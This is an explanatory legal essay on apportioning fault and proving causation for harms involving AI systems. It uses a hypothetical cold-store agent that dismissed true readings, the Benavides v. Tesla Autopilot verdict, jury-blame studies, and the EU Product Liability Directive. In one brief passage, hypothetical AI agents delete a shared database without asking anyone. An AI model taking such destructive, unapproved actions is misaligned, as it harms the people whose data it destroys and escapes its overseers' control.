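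### Cause and fault in one number

Before setting percentages, a court should separate out any damage it can trace to one cause. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* quotes the rule from the older Second Restatement, which divides damages by cause where the harms are distinct. The first $200,000 of spoiled stock in the cold store is a distinct harm, so only the remaining $800,000 needs percentages. If a jury instead put 40% of the whole $1,000,000 on the agent's developer, the developer would owe $400,000 rather than $320,000, and the extra $80,000 would be for stock that spoiled before the agent did anything wrong.

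For what remains, section 8 of the apportionment volume gives two factors. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. On strength, the commentary mentions how remote the conduct was, when it happened, and how the risk it created compares with the harm that followed. Strength can't mean necessity here, since the open door and the agent's silence were equally necessary.

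The percentage therefore mixes cause with fault. Suppose the customer has proved that careless design led to the agent's silence, and a jury puts 60% on the store (for its technician) and 40% on the developer. If the jury had also heard that the developer had known for months that its agent dismissed true readings, it might have reversed those figures, even though the door, the silence and the spoiled stock would be the same. Nobody could infer the agent's causal contribution from the 40%, because a strong causal connection with slight fault can produce the same number as a weaker connection with serious fault.

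UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability* explains that Canadian courts divide liability according to how far each party fell below the standard of care, not the "relative causal potency" of what each did. English and Scottish courts consider both.

Judges who agree on the facts can still assign very different percentages. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a driver going too fast hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus on a country road. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, a Scottish appeal court put 70% on her, and the UK Supreme Court put 50%, which made her damages five times what they were after the trial. Lord Reed wrote that no court can reach a demonstrably correct split. There is no common scale for comparing the girl's failure to look after herself with the driver's failure to look after other people.

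The forms jurors fill in do not separate the two factors either. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025) tells jurors to "compare the negligence" of each person. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2003) asks what "percentage of responsibility" they assign. A *Special Verdict Form* from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who was driving a Tesla, asks for a "percentage of fault" and lists California's transport department as well as Tesla.

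All three forms require the percentages to add up to 100, so jurors cannot attribute part of a harm to bad luck, and each party's share depends on which other parties the form lists. If the form in the cold-store case left out the maintenance firm that never repaired the sensor, jurors would have to divide its share between the store and the developer.

### From percentages to payments

Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own percentage. Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole amount from any one of them. A party that has paid more than its share can then bring a *contribution claim* against the others for the excess. With 60% on the store and 40% on the developer, the rules work out like this for the $800,000:

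| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | The store pays $480,000 and the developer $320,000 | The customer may collect all $800,000 from the developer, which can claim $480,000 from the store |
| The store is bankrupt | The customer receives $320,000 | The customer receives $800,000 from the developer, which cannot recover the $480,000 |

The main difference is who bears the loss when a party can't pay. Under joint and several liability, a developer with 40% of the responsibility can be made to pay the full $800,000. The justification is that its agent's failure was a necessary cause of the entire loss, though the result may seem unfair to the developer. The rule is harder to defend when the only party with money has just 1% of the responsibility. In any case, the claimant cannot collect twice. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*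 (2000) describes how Pennsylvania courts let an injured person pursue a single wrongdoer for an entire judgment, but barred further claims once somebody had paid it.

England uses joint and several liability, but Florida abolished it for most cases in 2006. California keeps it for economic losses, such as spoiled stock, but not for pain and suffering. A developer could therefore owe $800,000 in one state and $320,000 in another, even if the findings were identical.

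*Comparative fault* reduces a claimant's damages to account for the claimant's own carelessness. Suppose the customer had ignored an instruction not to stack goods near the door, and the jury assigned 10% of the fault to the customer, 54% to the store and 36% to the developer. The customer would bear $80,000 of the loss, and the developer's several share would fall to $288,000.

Some states reduce claimants' damages by their own share of the fault, however large it is. Most states award them nothing if their share reaches 50% or, in some of these states, exceeds 50%. Near that line, a small difference of opinion among jurors can decide whether someone hurt while using an AI system recovers about half of their losses or nothing.

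### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known percentage for a harm involving a person and an automated system comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

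McGee was open about his part in the crash. A CarComplaints article, *Benavides v. Tesla*, quotes him telling the emergency services that he had dropped his phone and was looking down. He also told police that he had been using cruise control and could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road.

He had also been pressing the accelerator, as the driver in Katy did. According to Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion, this overrode the car's cruise control, and his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The car gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact, including a visual warning that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the pedal.

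Benavides's family and Angulo did not need to deny any of this. They put four theories to the jury about what Tesla should have done:

- restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, using the car's location (known as *geofencing*)
- watch the driver with a camera instead of relying on hands on the wheel
- make the automatic brakes respond to hazards outside the car's lane
- give better warnings

Tesla answered that McGee alone caused the crash and that none of the best 2019 cars would have avoided it in those conditions. McGee had never read the owner's manual, so better wording in it would have changed nothing. He drove the road every week and knew that the car stopped at that sign only when he braked.

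The pressed accelerator weakens the braking theory more than the geofencing theory, since a driver who overrides a car's controls can hardly expect it to stop. McGee had thought of Autopilot as something that would help if he made a mistake, and if it had refused to run on that road, he might not have taken his eyes off the road. Tesla called this speculation, and drivers do reach for phones in cars that have no automation. The but-for question is what McGee would have done in a different car, which investigators cannot test with repeated runs as they can with an AI agent.

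### From 33% to $243 million

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) explains. It put 67% on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The damages followed from those figures:

| | Total the jury set | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
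| Dillon Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
| All compensation | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 | Not reduced |
| Tesla's total | | $242,570,000 |

McGee's 67% comes to $86,430,000, which Tesla does not have to cover. He was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the claimants, so he took no part in the argument over how large his share should be. Tesla had every reason to argue for a larger share, and the claimants for a smaller one, since McGee had already paid them.

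Most of what Tesla owes does not depend directly on the 33%. It is punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and which the jury set separately. They bring the total Tesla owes to almost six times its share of the compensation. The percentage could still affect them, because Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and the parties dispute whether to multiply the full $129 million or only Tesla's share of $42.57 million. The award is below the $387 million cap that the full amount would give, but above the $127.71 million cap that Tesla's share would give. If Tesla is right that only its share counts, each percentage point of fault adds $1.29 million to the compensation it owes and $3.87 million to the cap on punitive damages.

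In its motion, Tesla gives an example of what could happen otherwise. A company with 1% of the responsibility for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

### What the 33% leaves open

Tesla wanted a new trial if the evidence failed to support even one of the four theories, because nobody can tell which of them the jury accepted. That uncertainty also limits what anyone can learn from the verdict. If the jurors relied on the automatic brakes, the 33% reflects the car's failure to brake. If they relied on geofencing or warnings, it reflects decisions people at Tesla made about where to allow Autopilot and what to tell drivers, and the system may have worked as its engineers intended. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the jury held an AI one-third responsible for the death.

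The jurors also had to compare McGee's recklessness with a different kind of thing, a property of Tesla's car. The claims against Tesla were for *strict liability*, which does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. The Florida Supreme Court's *In Re Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* lets jurors call a design defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

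We can't tell from the percentages why the jurors gave Tesla the smaller share. They may have thought the design was only weakly connected to the crash, or that the connection was strong but McGee had behaved much worse. They may simply have settled on a split of one-third and two-thirds. Tesla argued that the evidence supported a share for McGee "much closer to 100% than 67%", but it did not offer a method for calculating one.

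Tesla also blamed the result on what the jury had heard about other accidents, the company's handling of the crash data and its chief executive, Elon Musk. The jury awarded $20 million more in compensation than the claimants' lawyers had suggested. This gives Tesla's complaint some support, but it is more relevant to the size of the damages than to how the jury split the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. According to the CarComplaints article, which is hostile to the ruling, she thought McGee might not have known how little he should trust Autopilot and might have had trouble accessing the manual's warnings.

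Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Several supporters of Tesla filed briefs on July 9, 2026. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more, and that manufacturers will therefore stop adding safety technologies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also wants the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

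The Chamber's worry about innovation is a reason to limit liability, but it is irrelevant to whether a different design would have kept McGee watching the road.

### Few verdicts to compare

One verdict is weak evidence of what juries generally do, and there are few others. Fortune (2023) describes a trial in Riverside, California, over a Model 3 that veered off a freeway in 2019 and hit a tree, killing Micah Lee. That jury decided for Tesla. Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports that many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial. Tesla settled the Huang case in April 2024, just before trial was due to start, so no jury divided responsibility for his death between Tesla and anyone else. In September 2025, a month after the Miami verdict, Tesla settled a case over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado, again shortly before trial.

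Condon also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, which was more than the $42.57 million it would have owed in compensation alone. The punitive damages made the refusal expensive, so they may have encouraged later settlements more than the 33% share of fault did.

The victims in *Benavides* were also unusual in that they were not driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A driver found 67% at fault, as the driver in *Benavides* was, would recover nothing in most states.

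### Do people blame the nearest human?

With so few verdicts, experiments are a better way to find out whether people treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicted that they would. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who lost control of their aircraft in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

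Edmond Awad and colleagues tested something close to this in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a study they published in 2020. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control cars, a main driver was in charge and a second driver could step in. The researchers varied which of the two was a human and which was a machine, and compared these cars with ones that had a single driver. They also varied who had made a mistake:

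| What happened | Whom participants blamed more |
|---|---|
| The main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver wrongly stepped in | The second driver, whether human or machine |
| The main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing; one was human and one a machine | The human |
| The same two mistakes, by two humans or two machines | Neither; participants blamed both about equally |

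The last row makes the result convincing because it shows that the two mistakes seemed about equally bad when the drivers were of the same kind, so the machine's lower blame came from its being a machine. The first row counts against a stronger version of Elish's idea, since people did not spare a machine from blame when it alone made a mistake.

*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports the opposite bias. Participants judged an automated system and its makers more harshly for a crash the system caused than they judged the human sharing control for a crash the human caused. Both results can be true, because Liu and Du compared one party's mistake with the other's, while the effect in Awad's study appeared when both parties made a mistake, as both did in the cold store.

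When an AI only gives advice, a human makes the final decision. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

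Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) came closer to a courtroom question in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They told 652 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain, and another 682 about a missed lung cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. For the brain bleed, the results were:

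| What participants heard about the AI | Decided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| There was none | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of people who decided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was 6.3 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. The pattern was similar for the cancer, where 78.7% decided against the radiologist when the AI had found it, 65.2% with no AI and 63.5% when both had missed it. For the bleed, telling people how often the AI raised false alarms removed the penalty for disagreeing with it, so a lawyer who gets that statistic into evidence could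 change the outcome.

This fits Elish's idea quite well, because the radiologist benefited little when the machine also failed. But participants judged only the radiologist, so the study does not show what they would have done if the form had also listed the developer.

The Tempe crash looks more like a moral crumple zone than *Benavides* does, since only Uber's operator was held criminally liable. In *Benavides*, McGee got the larger percentage, as Awad's results would suggest when both sides are at fault. But he also had far more control than Elish's operators, with his foot on the accelerator and a clear view of the junction, so an unbiased jury could have assigned him 67% or more. Tesla, the company behind the technology, will also pay $243 million if the judgment survives.

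Unlike participants in an experiment, jurors spend weeks with the evidence, hear lawyers for both sides and have to agree with one another. In *Benavides* they heard about a company and its famous chief executive, whereas participants in Awad's study read about a machine. A claimant's lawyer who expects jurors to treat a machine leniently has good reason to talk about the people who designed it.

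The cost of any bias depends on the liability rule. If jurors in the cold-store case moved ten percentage points from the developer to the store because they found a technician easier to blame than an agent, the developer's share would fall by $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer could still collect the full $800,000 from the developer. Under several liability, the customer would have to collect that $80,000 from the store, and would lose it if the store were bankrupt.

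## Deciding when the cause cannot be shown

Jurors set percentages only after the customer has proved that each party's conduct helped to cause the loss. Sometimes nobody can prove this because the records were lost, deleted or never kept. In other cases the records exist, but nobody can explain or reproduce what the system did. Mandagere reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement treats these as separate problems.

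A court can often decide what caused a harm even when nobody can explain the AI's behaviour. To succeed against the developer, the customer must show that careless design caused the agent's silence and that the silence caused the stock to spoil. The model's opacity affects only the first link, which replay experiments can often establish without anyone understanding the model. Those experiments fail if the developer no longer has the version that ran that night, or if the results don't clearly favour either side.

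### The cold store without logs

Suppose the developer has deleted the agent's transcripts, and the store kept no record of how quickly its on-call staff respond to alarms. Everyone accepts that the agent raised no alarm because it was carelessly designed. But nobody knows whether anyone would have reached the store in time, and experts on both sides estimate a 60% chance that an alarm would have saved the $800,000 of stock.

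On the balance of probabilities, the customer has proved its case and can recover $800,000. If the experts had put the probability at 40%, it would recover nothing. Courts can soften this result in several ways, some of which depart much further from ordinary proof than others.

### Reading the evidence in the claimant's favour

The mildest response leaves the burden and standard of proof alone and changes how the judge weighs the evidence. *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) concerned a man who had worked on the company's ships and lost some of his hearing. The company should have measured the noise on board but never did. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically when the defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove.

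Mandagere gives two examples of how the Statement applies this to AI: a developer might have failed to make its application record certain inputs, or a professional might not have written down why they relied on an output. A&O Shearman adds that a court could draw inferences from the missing records.

*Keefe* applies only if the defendant should have kept the records. A developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days under a reasonable policy may have breached no duty, in which case *Keefe* would not help the customer. It also would not help the customer prove response times against the developer, because the store failed to record them. It could make a difference in a claim against the store. If the on-call manager testifies that she would have needed three hours, but an old text message shows that she once arrived in 20 minutes, the judge might rely on the message instead of her testimony.

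Judging the customer's evidence benevolently seems fair because it puts the risk of missing evidence on whoever should have kept it. But the customer still needs some evidence, and there is no way to say how benevolently the judge should view it.

### Making the defendants disprove it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California both fired carelessly towards a companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. There was a 50% chance that each man had fired it, so neither would have been liable under the ordinary standard of proof. The Supreme Court of California instead required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. Because neither could, Summers could recover all his damages from either man.

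The rule applies when every defendant was careless and one of them must have caused the harm. Suppose two companies' AI agents share a login to a database, and one of the agents deletes the database. Both companies had carelessly let their agents delete data without asking anyone, and the log shows only the shared login. These facts fit *Summers* well. The cold store case does not fit, because everyone knows what the technician and the agent did, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone would have answered an alarm.

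Shifting the burden to the developer also changes the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin for any estimate, as it was for some of the buildings in *Corban*. If the experts agree that an alarm had a 40% chance of helping, a developer that bears the burden can still win by pointing to the 60% chance that it would have been useless. Even in *Summers*, if there had been three hunters, each could have argued that he was probably innocent. The rule then works only if courts refuse to accept that arithmetic as a defence.

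The argument for the rule is that a blameless victim should be compensated even when no one can show which of two careless parties caused the harm. The rule also gives both companies a strong reason to log which agent did what. The objection is that one company will have to pay for damage it did not cause.

### Accepting an increase in risk

The House of Lords discussed *Summers* when it decided *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Medical experts could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The Lords held that an employer's breach need only have *materially increased the risk*. This test is looser than material contribution, which requires a contribution to the harm itself.

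The claimant must show that the limits of science make ordinary proof impossible. The possible causes must also work in much the same way, as asbestos from two different employers does. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby lost most of his sight. The excess oxygen was one of several quite different possible causes, and the House of Lords held that adding another possible cause did not prove that the oxygen was responsible.

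The Taskforce leaves open whether *Fairchild* could apply to AI. The Statement, as quoted by Mandagere, suggests that a system's "black box" nature "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way". A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although the Statement says some people think they should. So for now, *Fairchild* probably would not help the owner of spoiled stock.

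Without the rule, employers in *Fairchild* could have escaped liability because other employers had been careless too. The argument is weaker for AI because a developer can often preserve an agent and rerun it, whereas nobody could go back and watch a cancer begin. Before accepting that proof is impossible, a court should ask whether that is only because someone discarded the system. If so, *Keefe* is the better precedent. Many AI failures also resemble *Wilsher* more than *Fairchild*, because a faulty sensor, a badly worded setting and a flaw in training are different kinds of cause.

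The rule can also make a party pay for the whole loss when it added only a small risk. If the agent's silence had added only a 10% chance of losing the stock, the developer would still owe the full $800,000. The House of Lords dealt with this in *Barker v Corus* (2006) by limiting each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma, but not for other diseases.

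### Paying in proportion to the probability

*Proportional damages* equal the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. In the cold store case, the customer would receive $480,000 if that probability were 60% and $320,000 if it were 40%.

In medical cases, some American courts award damages in proportion to the chance the patient lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was negligent and put the full damages at $875,000, so it awarded 37.5% of that amount, or $328,125. Massachusetts' highest court upheld this approach, but only for medical malpractice.

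The House of Lords rejected proportional damages for a similar claim in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, by which time he had lost a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded 25% of the full damages, but the Lords reduced that to nothing. English courts award damages for some lost chances that depended on what another person would have done, such as when a solicitor's carelessness deprives a client of the chance of a better deal. The customer could argue that their lost chance similarly depended on how the on-call manager would have responded, but courts have mostly limited this approach to financial losses.

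A developer sells the same agent to many customers, so it helps to imagine 100 stores that each lose $800,000 on a night like this one:

| Chance that an alarm would have saved the stock | Losses the silence really caused | Rule | Developer pays | Total over- and underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $48 million | Ordinary proof | $80 million | $32 million |
| 60% | $48 million | Proportional damages | $48 million | $38.4 million |
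| 40% | $32 million | Ordinary proof | $0 | $32 million |
| 40% | $32 million | Proportional damages | $32 million | $38.4 million |

Proportional damages make the developer pay for exactly as much harm as it caused, so it has the right incentive to fix the agent. Under ordinary proof at 40%, it could cause $32 million of harm and pay nothing. But ordinary proof does better in the last column. Under proportional damages at 60%, all 100 customers receive the wrong amount. The 60 whose stock an alarm would have saved each get $320,000 too little, and the other 40 each get $480,000 for a loss the agent did not cause.

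Proportional damages also require a probability that the court can trust, though mistaking 51% for 49% would change the award far less than it would under ordinary proof. They also make weak claims worth bringing, since a 5% chance of causation would be worth $40,000, so a court might want to set a minimum probability.

### Which rules reward deleting the logs?

Suppose that complete records cost nothing to keep and always show what caused the harm. If there is a 40% chance that the developer caused it, a developer without records pays nothing under ordinary proof. With records, it has a 40% chance of paying $800,000, an expected cost of $320,000, so it does better by deleting the records. At 60%, keeping records is better for the developer because it reduces the expected payment from $800,000 to $480,000.

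*Keefe* helps to correct this. If the developer had a duty to keep the records, a judge may resolve any doubts created by their deletion against the developer, so deleting them is no longer safe. Full liability under *Fairchild* also gives the developer a reason to keep records, since it would otherwise pay $800,000 even at 40%.

Proportional damages give the developer no reason to keep or discard its records, because at 40% it expects to pay $320,000 either way. Storage costs money, so in practice the developer would have a small reason to keep nothing. Any court that adopted proportional damages would also need a rule like *Keefe*.

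### The European Union's presumptions

From December 9, 2026, some people in Europe will have another way to seek compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software. Under a May 2026 correction, the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 8. Older products stay under the previous directive.

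The cold-store customer could not use the Directive to claim for the stock, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes and covers only damage suffered by natural persons. But if some meat warmed after midnight without looking spoiled, reached a shop, and made a shopper ill, she could claim against the agent's developer. A court deciding whether the agent was defective would have to consider its failure to do its job, since an alarm's purpose is to prevent damage.

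She would still have to prove the defect, her illness and the causal link between them, but the European Union's rules help in several ways:

- *Disclosure*: once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence that it has. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask for evidence from her.
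- *Presumption of a defect*: the court presumes one if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- *Presumption of a causal link*: the court presumes one if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. Food poisoning is typical of a cold store whose alarm does not sound.
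- *Excessive difficulty*: if she still cannot prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that it is likely. The Directive's preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce temperature data showing that this batch never warmed, or laboratory results showing that the bacteria came from her kitchen. It could also defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That should be hard to prove when the defect is that an agent dismisses true readings, because a tester can discover this behaviour without knowing what inside the model produces it.

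European courts had already moved in this direction. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling that allowed courts to infer that a vaccine was defective and caused harm from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Under a 2015 ruling, a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The pacemaker ruling suits software especially well because every customer with the same version has an identical copy.

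How much the test of likelihood helps depends on the country. Where the balance of probabilities applies, a 60% chance that a fact is true is enough to prove it. German judges normally have to be convinced that the fact is true, and a 60% chance would not convince them.

The best argument for the presumptions is that the manufacturer has the evidence and usually understands it better than the person it injured. But a manufacturer will sometimes pay for harm it did not cause because it cannot prove otherwise. The Directive also gives a developer a clearer reason to hand over records than to create them. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never logged anything has nothing to withhold, though the shopper might still rely on excessive difficulty in proving the case.

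The open door would not reduce what the developer owes her. When a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage, the manufacturer is liable for all of it. If her illness cost her $30,000, she could recover all of that from the developer, which would then have to seek a contribution from the store under national law. A court could reduce her damages only for her own fault, such as leaving the meat in a hot car.

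### Four days before the deadline

Member states have until December 9 to put the Directive into national law, and many started late. In the late summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's law appeared in its official gazette on October 27, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Sweden's proposed start date is January 1, 2027, after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in late countries may have to use the old rules for a while.

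The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed a test that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", which the Directive may not allow.

The Directive does not change the rules for proving negligence. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but Socialist and Green politicians were still calling for its return in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

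The law will differ within the United Kingdom. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement the Directive by the same deadline. Whittaker explains that strict product liability in England probably does not cover purely software AI systems, though the Law Commission plans to review this. A shopper who fell ill in Belfast could therefore benefit from the presumptions once the law is in place, while one who ate the same meat in Liverpool would have to prove that the developer was careless.
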